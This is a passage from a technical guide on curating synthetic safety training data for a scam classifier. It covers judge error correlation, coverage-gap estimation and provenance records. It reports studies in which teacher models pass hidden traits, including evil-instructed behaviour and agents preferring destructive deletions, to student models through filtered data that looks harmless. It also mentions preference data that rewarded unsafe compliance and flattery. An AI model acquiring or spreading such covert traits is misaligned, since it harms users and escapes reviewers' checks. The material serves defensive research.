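The team should spend some of that human time on pairs the filter rejected. Suppose it discards 1,200 pairs and a fraud investigator reads a random 100 of them. If 30 are good, the filter has probably discarded about 360 good pairs. The investigator should also read every rejected pair from the smaller cells, because a random 100 might contain none of the 15 lost recovery scams. Comparing discard rates across cells, languages and authors will show where to look first.

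Many rejected drafts can be saved. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses why each draft failed and generates a targeted replacement. This recovered more usable data than trying again, and it caught more of the faults the researchers had planted. For the scam project, automatic repair suits clumsy or incomplete drafts. It is risky for disputed labels, which a person should settle, because the repair could turn a recovery scam into something the judge recognises more easily.

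### Counting joint misses

To measure shared mistakes, the team needs harmful pairs labeled by people who haven't seen any model's verdict. Ideally, people also write the requests, since requests written by the generator would have its usual gaps. The team then runs the generator and every candidate judge on the set and records which pairs each one misses.

Suppose the set has 400 harmful pairs. Judge A misses 40, judge B misses 40, and both miss the same 26. Independent judges would share about 4 misses. The joint miss rate is 6.5%, so

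ρ = (0.065 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.61

Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate shared errors. That is enough to detect a strong correlation but not to measure a joint miss rate precisely. If two judges both missed the same 6 of 100 harmful pairs, the true joint miss rate could be from about 2% to 13%.

With three or more judges, the team should count the items that all of them miss instead of estimating the number from pairwise correlations. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of the models failed on the same 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The observed rate is based on only 17 problems, but no vote among the models could have got those problems right.

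An investigator should read all 26 cases that both judges missed in the scam test. If 17 of them involve a fee that the victim must pay to release a larger sum, the team has found a shared blind spot. Adding a third model might not fix it, so people should label every pair in the inheritance and recovery cells, including those that both judges approved.

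## Checking for traits that pass through harmless-looking data

People and judge models can only catch problems that show in the text. In *subliminal learning*, one model (the *student*) picks up a preference or habit from training on another model's output (the *teacher*'s), even though the text never mentions that trait. In safety work the generator is the teacher, so a fault in it might reach the next model through data that looks fine to every reviewer.

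### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A program discarded replies that contained anything else. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl instruction, and asked for its favourite animal in many different ways. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that it chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. A control model was trained on numbers written without the owl instruction, so training on numbers alone does not explain the change.

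Teachers also passed on preferences through computer code and worked mathematics. The team fine-tuned some teachers to behave badly in general, and students trained on those teachers' number lists picked up some of that behaviour.

The effect was most consistent when the teacher and student started as the same model. A safety team can easily meet that condition by accident, because it is convenient to write the drafts with the same open-weight model that the team then trains.

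### Why the starting model matters

A theorem from Cloud and colleagues explains the condition. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and fine-tuning then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output on some input responds to each weight. The two models' outputs on that input now differ by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size η to close the gap, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. To see whether this takes it towards the teacher, multiply the step by d:

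(student's step) · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Copying the teacher's numbers pulls the student's weights in the same direction that gave the teacher its trait. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a similar result for the student's answers as well as its weights.

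The proof covers only one small step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) follows the effect through a full training run. The teacher was a small network trained to read handwritten digits. It had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights, saw only images of random noise, and learned to match the spare outputs. It then read real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. On average, its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that improves digit reading, with a cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the small component along that direction from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs just as well.

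The formula gives only the direction of the effect, so it can't predict how much of a trait a student will pick up. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teacher models to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained student models to copy only the teachers' outputs on digits. Students with a narrow, simple network made the clothing error about 41% as often as their teachers. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, picked up almost none of it.

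The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl teacher, because only its instructions changed, not its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like activation steering, because it adds roughly the same vector to the teacher's activations each time. The student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, its students acquired almost none of the preference. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs were too weak to change the model's stated favourite, and students did not acquire those preferences. Different models represent the same animal with different vectors, which would explain why a preference usually doesn't transfer when the student is a different model from the teacher. However, the vector does not account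 for the whole effect.

### Preferences in faithful paraphrases

Rewording seems to leave a model less room for its own opinions than any other job. The scam team might use it to replace a stock refusal. Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether rewording is as safe as it seems, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student.

The experiment started with 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A teacher model told to love a particular animal paraphrased each sentence several times, and a judge model kept only paraphrases scoring above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness. A program then removed any that contained words related to the animal. The student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, while a control student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction.

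Preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in the control student, and preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. Preferences for the other three animals changed much less, by 2.6 points for elephants, 2.1 for wolves and 3.6 for owls, which could be chance.

The researchers then gave the dolphin and eagle teachers sentences to paraphrase that insulted their favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Control students trained on paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so the frequent mentions of the animals did not cause the increase.

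A few softened insults could also explain some of the result. A second judge model rechecked thousands of the paraphrases and rejected 1% to 2% of them, and Gisler and colleagues found only nine that had weakened or reversed an insult. But no person checked a random sample, so slight differences in meaning may remain. The study also covers only one small model and animal preferences. It is still the closest experiment to a model rewording safety data, and it gives a reason to record rewording as a model's contribution even when a person wrote the original.

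### Agents that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful trait, a tendency to delete things, could pass from one model to another through harmless-looking data. They fine-tuned a Llama model, the teacher, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as listing files, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They trained a student from the same Llama model on the remaining plans, then gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or take a milder step.

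The researchers used two controls. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

| Model | Destructive action first, one-step test | Destructive action first, test with several steps | Episodes that ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
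| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter a great deal in the one-step test because even the control students became more destructive when they copied the teachers' short plans for immediate action. When agents could investigate before acting, the control students returned almost to normal, while the deletion teacher's students stayed 20 points above the reversible-action control.

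The 35.5% average comes from three training runs with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. In the 8.8% case, removing a single training example and training again gave 27.8%. A team that trained only one student could therefore find the problem modest or alarming, depending on the run. With so few runs, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but all three rates were well above the original model's.

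The students mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Their default changed when the instructions left the choice open.

### Does it depend on cheap fine-tuning?

The most direct challenge to all this comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular way to fine-tune a model cheaply. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W, learns two much smaller matrices A and B, and uses

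W + (α/r) BA

where α sets the size of the change and r, the rank, limits how many independent directions it can take. In their tests on open-weight models, transfer was weak when r was very low, stronger at intermediate values, and weak again at high ones. With full fine-tuning it vanished. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three language models.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a model with a preference for wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time when tested with the same system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

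These results make subliminal learning look fragile, but they are less reassuring for a safety team than the word "artifact" suggests. Many teams use LoRA because it costs less than full fine-tuning. A guard model normally has the same fixed instructions in training and in use, so the prompts would match. Kitkana and Arora's digit reader picked up its skill without LoRA, so the effect doesn't require LoRA in every kind of network. The most consistent results in language models come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Full fine-tuning seems a useful precaution for small open-weight models, but nobody has shown that it helps with large commercial ones.

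Results also differ between model families. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. In the most extreme case, Qwen named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. For Llama 3.1, Nief and colleagues found no transfer of preferences, while Blank and colleagues, using LoRA, found that preferences did transfer.

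Using a generator from a different model family than the student lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. When Dang and colleagues trained a Qwen student on the Llama deletion teacher's plans, the student chose destruction first 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2% before training. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the rate fell to 3.6% in one of the three runs.

### More data makes a trait clearer

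A small pilot can miss a trait that appears at full size. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on different numbers of lists from teacher models, each with a preference for one of 16 animals. The teacher's animal stood out from all the others for only 2 of the 16 with 1,000 lists, but for 14 with 40,000. At the smaller sizes, a student whose teacher preferred tigers might favour lions instead. Repeating a few lists many times worked less well than using many different ones, even with the same total amount of training.

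The team also tried a teacher instructed to be evil. Its students gave unsafe answers to open questions 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 number lists and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. The scam dataset also has 10,000 items.

A team that looks only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss what the students picked up. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, close to the 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and far above the original model's 8%. They had picked up the teacher's focus on cats without its dislike of them. The dislike did pass to students when the teacher hated the colour crimson. Those students named crimson as their favourite in 3% of answers, compared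 with 65% for students of a crimson-loving teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that pick up both the teacher's trait and related ones.

Ordinary prose may carry traits in a second way, through faint differences in meaning that add up over thousands of items. These could affect a student from any model family, because they don't depend on shared weights. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for them in datasets whose teachers favoured a subject such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, after a filter had removed explicit mentions of it. They subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer from the embedding of the teacher's answer to the same prompt, averaged these differences over the dataset, and looked up the words closest to the result.

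For GPT-4.1's answers biased towards the UK, the closest words included "telly" and "bloke". For Gemma's, they included "Antiques" and "Vintage". The best version of the method scored 0.83 at identifying the subject of the bias, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when the unbiased answers came from the same model as the biased ones. It scored 0.46 when they came from other models. The method doesn't show whether a dataset is for or against its subject, and the researchers tested it only on datasets that came entirely from one biased teacher. But it covers the dataset as a whole, which matters because screening the content alone has failed to stop such transfer in stress tests.

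### Induced traits and ordinary generators

In all these experiments, researchers gave the teacher a trait on purpose, usually a strong one. None of them shows an ordinary safety pipeline passing on a trait that nobody had noticed. They also don't show what happens when people rewrite half the drafts, or when several generators and human writers share the work. Those steps might dilute a trait, but that is a guess.

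The scam classifier also differs from most of the students described here, which learned to reproduce the teacher's text. It reads the text but learns to produce only a label, so it is probably less likely to pick up a hidden trait, though labels from a model can still contain that model's visible errors. The risk is higher for an assistant trained on the generator's refusals, or a guard model that learns to write out its reasoning in the generator's words. For the scam team, missing examples of recovery scams and visible label cues are more likely problems than a hidden trait, and they deserve more of the budget.

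One common practice does resemble the experiments. A team that can't get harmful drafts from a polite generator may instruct it to play a ruthless fraudster, or steer it in that direction. This induces a trait, much like telling the teacher to be evil. If the same instructions are still in place when the generator writes refusals and helpful answers, a student trained on those responses could pick up the trait too. Using plain instructions for the harmless half avoids this, but the harmful and harmless examples then come from different sources, so the team would have to check whether the wording contains new cues to the label.

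### Testing the generator, keeping records and comparing students

The easiest check is to test the generator itself, set up exactly as it is when it writes the drafts, with the same system prompt and any steering switched on. Gisler and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both recommend testing the generator. The scam team could ask it 200 questions outside the drafting task, such as whether an heir should expect to pay a fee before receiving money, and repeat each one 20 times. The team could then put the same questions to the generator without the drafting instructions, and to another company's model. If the generator defends advance fees only when it has the drafting instructions, the instructions are the cause.

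The team also needs a *provenance record* for every item. This should state:

- which model and version wrote the request, the response and the proposed label
- the system prompt, sampling settings and any steering
- which model reworded the item later, if any
- who edited it, with the text before and after
- which base model the generator came from, if its developer discloses this

A record of which model wrote or reworded each item is easy to keep during drafting but nearly impossible to reconstruct afterwards. If someone later discovers that one generator treats release fees as normal, the team can find and replace its 3,800 items, including human-written ones that it reworded. The team can also use the record to determine which model should supply the unbiased answers for Jürß and Liò's method.

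*Comparison students* are copies of one model trained on data from different generators. Differences in how they behave can reveal a trait that nobody thought to ask the generator about. If each generator writes its own items, the students may differ because one generator wrote fewer inheritance scams. The team can avoid this by having both generators reword the same 5,000 human-written responses, as in the paraphrase experiment. The subjects and labels then match, so any consistent difference between the students comes from the rewording. A third group trained on the original responses shows which generator caused the difference.

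These students should start from the same model as the final product and use the same fine-tuning method, or they may not pick up traits that transfer only between models with shared weights. If that model is too large to train repeatedly, a smaller relative is a reasonable substitute because Dang and colleagues found some transfer between Llama models of different sizes. Where possible, the students should train on as much data as the real dataset contains. Dong and colleagues recommend this because a student trained on 500 items may show no sign of a trait.

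One student per generator isn't enough, because results can vary widely between runs. Dang's three runs had a standard deviation of 25.6 percentage points. If the scam team's students varied that much, the average of three would have a standard error of about 15 points, and reducing it to about 5 points would take 26 students. Most traits may vary less, and small students take little compute to train. Dang's whole set of experiments needs about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

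The questions for the students should cover subjects related to scams as well as scams themselves, because a trait may change form when a student picks it up. For students trained with LoRA, the team could also try a method from Amjith and colleagues, which translates the change in a model's weights into the words that the change makes more likely. The method identified the planted trait in nearly every student they trained, but nobody has shown that it can find a weak, accidental trait.

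Suppose ten students trained on generator A's rewording advise paying a release fee in 14% of test conversations, compared with 5% for generator B's students and 4% for those trained on the original text. The team can use its records to replace A's items with B's and train ten more students. If the new students' rate falls to about 5%, A's wording was the cause, and the team should stop using A to write responses even if no reviewer can point to a bad sentence.

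## Estimating what the finished dataset is missing

The scam team has now drafted, reviewed and filtered its 10,000 pairs. It can count how many cells of its grid are full, but that count can't reveal kinds of scam that the grid leaves out. To find those, the team has to compare the dataset with examples from another source.

Generating more drafts with the same model won't show what the dataset is missing. If the generator never writes about recruiting money mules, another 1,000 drafts probably won't mention them either. Nearly every new draft will have a close match in the dataset, so the dataset will look complete.

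### Where outside examples come from

One source is an *unassisted arm*, a part of the dataset written by people who know what the classifier is for but have seen no model output, not even a summary of it. Schroeder and colleagues could tell how far GPT-4's suggestions moved people's labels only because one group worked without the suggestions. An unassisted arm provides the same kind of comparison for missing cases. In the scam project, 20 people might write 25 pairs each, 500 in total.

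Those 20 people will also miss some cases, especially if they know about fraud mainly from the news, so the team should add cases from fraud investigators, complaint files and real user requests. Someone has to work out what request could have produced each message in the complaint files.

User requests need no such reconstruction, but reading them reduces users' privacy. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. Someone asking a chatbot about a suspicious transfer may well paste in an account number. The team should remove such details before anyone reads the requests.

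An outside example loses most of its value as a test for gaps if the team has already used it to design the grid or as a seed in the generator's instructions, because the dataset will then contain similar examples even if it is missing much else.

### Whether people wrote the human examples

Writers in the unassisted arm may use a chatbot without saying so. Their work would then resemble the generator's, and the dataset would seem to be missing less than it is.

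*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) gives an early estimate of how often crowd workers use a language model to write their answers. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish older human summaries from ChatGPT's, then ran it on 46 new ones. It flagged 21 of them (46%) as ChatGPT's, or 15 (33%) when they counted only those with a predicted probability of at least 98%.

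With so few summaries, the margins of error ran from 20% to 61%. The task was also laborious for people and easy for them to do with a chatbot. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

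Later evidence suggests a much lower average. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 people with records of their work on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of their 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of those ChatGPT-assisted submissions.

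These findings are compatible, because the 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies of many kinds. The rate could be higher for the scam project, since writing 25 scam pairs takes a while, and Sehgal and colleagues found that people were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks. Their figure may be too low because they had no records from other chatbots, which most of the participants also used, or too high because they studied only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

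The rate of chatbot use can depend more on the platform than on the task. In summer 2025, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. They found signs of chatbot use in 8% of responses from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk. Responses with these signs were also more alike, with an average embedding similarity of 0.535, compared with 0.347 for the rest.

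Contractors who train commercial models use chatbots too. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor describes seeing colleagues lose their jobs over it "all the time", but the article gives no rate. An internal document tells reviewers not to use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Detectors are especially unsuitable for short requests. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) notes that the detectors' developers intended them for long texts.

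Recording how people enter their text works better. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who either copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, or pasted text at least once for every open question. One participant pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with an answer, then deleted them. This method can wrongly flag people who draft their answers in another program, and it misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

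Blocking paste altogether can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of responses were irrelevant or as short as "yes" or "no", and at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot.

The scam team should tell writers plainly not to use a chatbot, record when they paste text, and limit how much each person contributes. A ban without checks gives little protection. Among submissions for which the researchers had made a payment decision, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 in which people had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban, and all 60 people were paid. For a small arm, a supervised session on computers without internet access is safest.

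The team should also check whether the items suspected of being chatbot-written are mostly harmless ones. A chatbot may refuse to write a scam but agree to write an ordinary banking request. If writers use it only for the harmless half of the dataset, a model trained on that data could learn to treat the chatbot's style as a sign that an item is harmless.

### Reading the items that have no close match

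Once the team trusts its outside examples, it can use embeddings to look for each one's closest match in the dataset. For an outside request u, the distance to that match is

gap(u) = 1 − the highest cos(u, x) for any request x in the dataset

The gap is 0 if the dataset contains an identical request, and it grows as the closest match becomes less similar. The team should compare requests with requests and responses with responses, because a long response can hide how unusual a request is. It should also compare items within one language, or the gap may partly reflect how well the embedding model handles Hindi.

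No particular gap proves that a case is missing. The simplest approach is to sort the outside items by gap and have a fraud investigator read those at the top, each beside its three closest matches. Suppose the investigator reads the top 100 of 500 and finds:

- 22 kinds of request that the dataset lacks, such as recruiting money mules
- 48 familiar scams in an unfamiliar style, such as half a pasted chat followed by "make her answer"
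- 30 that the dataset already covers well

The 48 are worth adding too, for their style.

The investigator should also read some items with small gaps. An embedding model may place a request for help running a recovery scam next to an honest question about recovering lost money, because the two share most of their words. If the investigator reads a random 50 of the other 400 items and finds two that the dataset lacks, that suggests about 16 among the 400, although with so few found, the number could be anywhere from 2 to 55.

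Labels can help find missing cases. If a harmful request from outside the dataset closely matches only harmless requests in it, the dataset may lack that kind of harmful request or mislabel it. A program can list every such disagreement, including those with small gaps.

### Comparing features inside a model

An embedding reduces a text to a single point, which makes it hard to tell why two texts are far apart. A *sparse autoencoder* gives a more detailed comparison by breaking a model's activations into parts that people can often interpret.

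At each layer, the model Qwen3-8B represents a token as a vector h of 4,096 numbers. A single number in that vector seldom corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of about 65,000 directions and approximates the vector as a sum of just a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction from the dictionary, and each f is that direction's strength. During training, a program keeps only the largest 50 or 100 strengths, sets the rest to zero, and adjusts the dictionary so the sum is close to the original vector. Each direction is called a *feature*, and it *fires* when its strength is above zero.

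A person or a model infers what a feature represents from texts on which it fires strongly. The Qwen developers released sparse autoencoders for seven of their models in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In one example, a Qwen model had slipped into Chinese while answering a question in English, and a feature for Chinese text was firing strongly. Suppressing that feature removed the Chinese.

The Qwen researchers then used features to look for gaps in safety data. A judge model scored each feature's relevance to safety from a short description. The researchers ran a sample of an existing safety dataset, WildJailbreak, through Qwen3-8B and listed the relevant features that never fired. For each target feature, a model wrote a direct request from the description, reworded it as a jailbreak, and wrote a matching refusal or helpful answer. The researchers kept only requests that made the target feature fire.

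This approach could find a case that the generator represents internally but never writes. A model's pretraining data may include thousands of pages about recovery scams, and the model may have a feature for them, even if it never produces an example when prompted for varied scams.

99.74% of the target features fired on the new data, far more than on the same number of randomly generated safety examples. But the researchers had selected the new examples because they made those features fire, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. They also counted a feature as covered if it fired on even one example, which may be too few to teach a model anything.

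The better test is how a model behaves after training. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus various sets of safety data, then tested it on harmful and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak:

| Safety data | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
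| 4,000 existing and 4,000 written for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Data written to cover missing features nearly matched 15 times as much existing data in overall accuracy. But that score averages success on harmful and harmless prompts, and the whole improvement came from refusing fewer harmless ones. Slightly more attacks succeeded than with random synthetic data (24% compared with 20%). The attack and refusal rates are all multiples of 0.5%, so there were probably about 200 prompts of each kind. If so, the rise in successful attacks could easily be chance, but the fall in refusals is too large to be. The method seems to reduce over-refusal, but this experiment gives no evidence that it helps a model recognise more kinds of harm.

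For the scam team, a comparison with outside examples would be more useful than a judge model's list of relevant features. Qwen's researchers suggest a simple measure for comparing two sets of test questions, which works for datasets too. If F(A) is the set of features that fire on dataset A, then

overlap(A, B) = number of features in both F(A) and F(B) ÷ number in F(A)

The percentage of shared features depends on which dataset you start from. Of the features that fire on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 63% also fire on the harder MATH set, but only 10% of the features that fire on MATH also fire on GSM8K.

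The team would use its outside examples as A and its own dataset as B. Suppose 4,000 features fire on the outside examples and 3,700 of those also fire on the dataset, for an overlap of 92.5%. The team can then read the outside examples on which the other 300 features fire. Features that fire on several examples are a sensible place to start, since a feature that fires on only one may reflect an odd name or a typing error.

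Features can miss gaps as well. If Qwen represents recovery scams and investment scams with the same feature, the overlap will look complete even if the dataset lacks one of them. The Qwen researchers found that features chosen to detect toxic English text worked less well in Arabic and Chinese than in several European languages, so the team should count features separately for its Arabic data.

### Finding what the data would teach

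The same tools can show what a dataset contains, including lessons nobody intended. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, a widely used public set of preference comparisons. They grouped features that tended to fire together, sorted the comparisons by subject, and looked for features that fired more on the preferred responses than on the rejected ones. They used these differences to predict what a model would learn.

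They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and measured which features changed in its responses. Predictions about features across the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in those changes. Predictions about how the model would respond to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%, partly because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

Dolci contained comparisons in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. The model did worse on tests of jailbreak resistance after preference training than before. Some comparisons also rewarded flattery in answers about physics, and some rewarded links to resources on sensitive subjects. When the researchers checked such links in the model's responses, almost all were made up.

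Bhalla and colleagues could not always fix a problem they knew about. They tried several ways of stopping the model from learning four of these narrower behaviours. The behaviours became less common on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant.

The scam team could compare harmful pairs with harmless ones in the same way. If features for advance payments fired often in the inheritance pairs, and nearly all of those pairs were labelled "harmless", that would point the team towards the mislabelled release-fee letters. It would not reveal that recovery scams are missing, because the comparison only covers pairs that are in the dataset.

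### Estimating how many kinds are still missing

Comparing the dataset with outside examples can find only the gaps those examples expose. *Capture–recapture* estimates how many kinds of case appear in neither the dataset nor the outside examples. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and later catch another batch. If two-thirds of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about two-thirds of the population.

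Suppose an investigator sorts the scam items into detailed kinds, such as "a fake police officer charges a fee to return stolen money", without knowing where each item came from. The assisted arm, which used the generator, contains 80 kinds. The unassisted arm contains 60, and 40 of the kinds appear in both. The assisted arm therefore has two-thirds of the kinds that unassisted people thought of. If it also has two-thirds of all kinds, the total is

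80 × 60 / 40 = 120

The two arms together contain 80 + 60 − 40 = 100 kinds, so an estimated 20 appear in neither. Chance alone gives this estimate a rough 95% range of 5 to 35.

The calculation assumes that finding a kind in one arm makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. That is seldom true, because fake bank messages occur to everybody. Suppose there are really 50 easy kinds and 175 hard ones:

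| | Easy kinds | Hard kinds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that exist | 50 | 175 | 225 |
| Assisted arm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Unassisted arm | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Both arms | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The team would see the same counts of 80, 60 and 40, and would again estimate that 20 kinds are missing, when the real number is 125. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum when both arms favour the same easy kinds.

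Hidden chatbot use makes this worse. If some of the unassisted writers used a chatbot and the arms shared 50 kinds instead of 40, the estimated total would be 96. The arms would contain 90 kinds between them, so only 6 would seem to be missing. The dataset would look more complete because the two arms were no longer as independent.

Inconsistent sorting usually has the opposite effect. If the investigator gives the same trick two names and the number of shared kinds falls to 30, the estimate rises to 160. A second person should sort a sample of the items to show how much the result depends on one person's categories.

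Very different sources give a better estimate than similar ones. People who file complaints and unassisted writers probably share fewer habits than two groups of writers from the same platform. The team could estimate the total from every pair of sources and should report the range of results, for example 110 to 260.

The estimate can help the team decide whether to keep looking, but it can't show which kinds are missing. The 20 kinds that only the unassisted writers thought of are more immediately useful, because the team can add examples of them.

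### Estimating what the next draft will add

*Good–Turing estimation*, developed by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, answers a narrower question: how likely is the next draft to be of a new kind? The estimate is

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of drafts

Suppose the investigator sorts 1,000 drafts by kind and 70 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next draft will be of a new kind is about 70/1,000, or 7%. To see why, suppose we remove one draft at random and treat it as the next to arrive. Its kind would be new only if none of the other 999 drafts shared it, which is true of 70 of the 1,000 drafts.

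The result applies only to more drafts from the same generator with the same instructions. Suppose the team produces 10,000 drafts and only 20 kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next draft is a new kind is then 0.2%, so more drafts would waste money. But if the generator never writes about recovery scams, their absence has no effect on the calculation. A low result means the generator is unlikely to produce many new kinds, which is a good reason to change the instructions or ask someone else for drafts.

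The team can apply the same formula to the unassisted arm. If its 500 items cover 60 kinds, and 25 of those kinds appear only once, another item from similar writers would have about a 5% chance of being a kind new to that arm, so it would still be worth paying those writers for more.

The team can also plot how many kinds it has found after 100, 200, 400 and 800 items. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known kinds of model failure grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Under logarithmic growth, going from 100 failures to 1,000 would reveal about as many new kinds as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The paper presents this as an assumption and says the necessary measurements are missing, so the team should rely on its own curve. If the curve flattens for items written by the generator but keeps rising for items written by people, that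 is a strong sign that the generator has stopped producing new kinds while others remain to be found.

### Turning a discovered gap into new examples

Adding the one outside example that revealed a gap won't teach a classifier much. Someone has to work out what that example has in common with other cases and write more of them.

In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) compared people with GPT-3.5 at suggesting classifiers' weaknesses and writing training examples for them. They collected errors that two older classifiers, BERT and Llama 2, had made with at least 65% confidence, mostly after a program had changed words or letters in the text. A person or GPT-3.5 then suggested a cause for an error and a different possible weakness, and wrote new training examples for both.

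Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples cut confident errors by 22.37% on average, compared with 15.78% for the human examples. GPT-3.5's examples cost $46, and the human examples cost $1,072. Both sets usually worked better than retraining on the known errors with corrected labels, so it was worth trying to generalise from the errors.

The results behind these averages differed widely between tasks. People did better at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where their examples cut BERT's errors by 35%, compared with 8% for examples from GPT-3.5. They did worse at deciding whether a passage answers a question, a less familiar task that several participants had not fully understood. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, which GPT-3.5 missed.

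Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, so the size of the gap between people and models is out of date, but knowing the subject is probably still important. For the scam project, an investigator could explain why a newly discovered scam works and write a few examples for a model to vary. The researchers supplied the errors, so the study does not show that a model can find missing kinds of examples without help.

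### What to do on a small budget

A team that can run only one procedure should collect about 200 outside examples and have an expert read all of them beside their closest matches in the dataset. Half could come from complaint files and half from unassisted writers. At two minutes each, the reading would take less than seven hours. Embeddings can help find the matches, but the team wouldn't need to rely on them to choose which examples to read.

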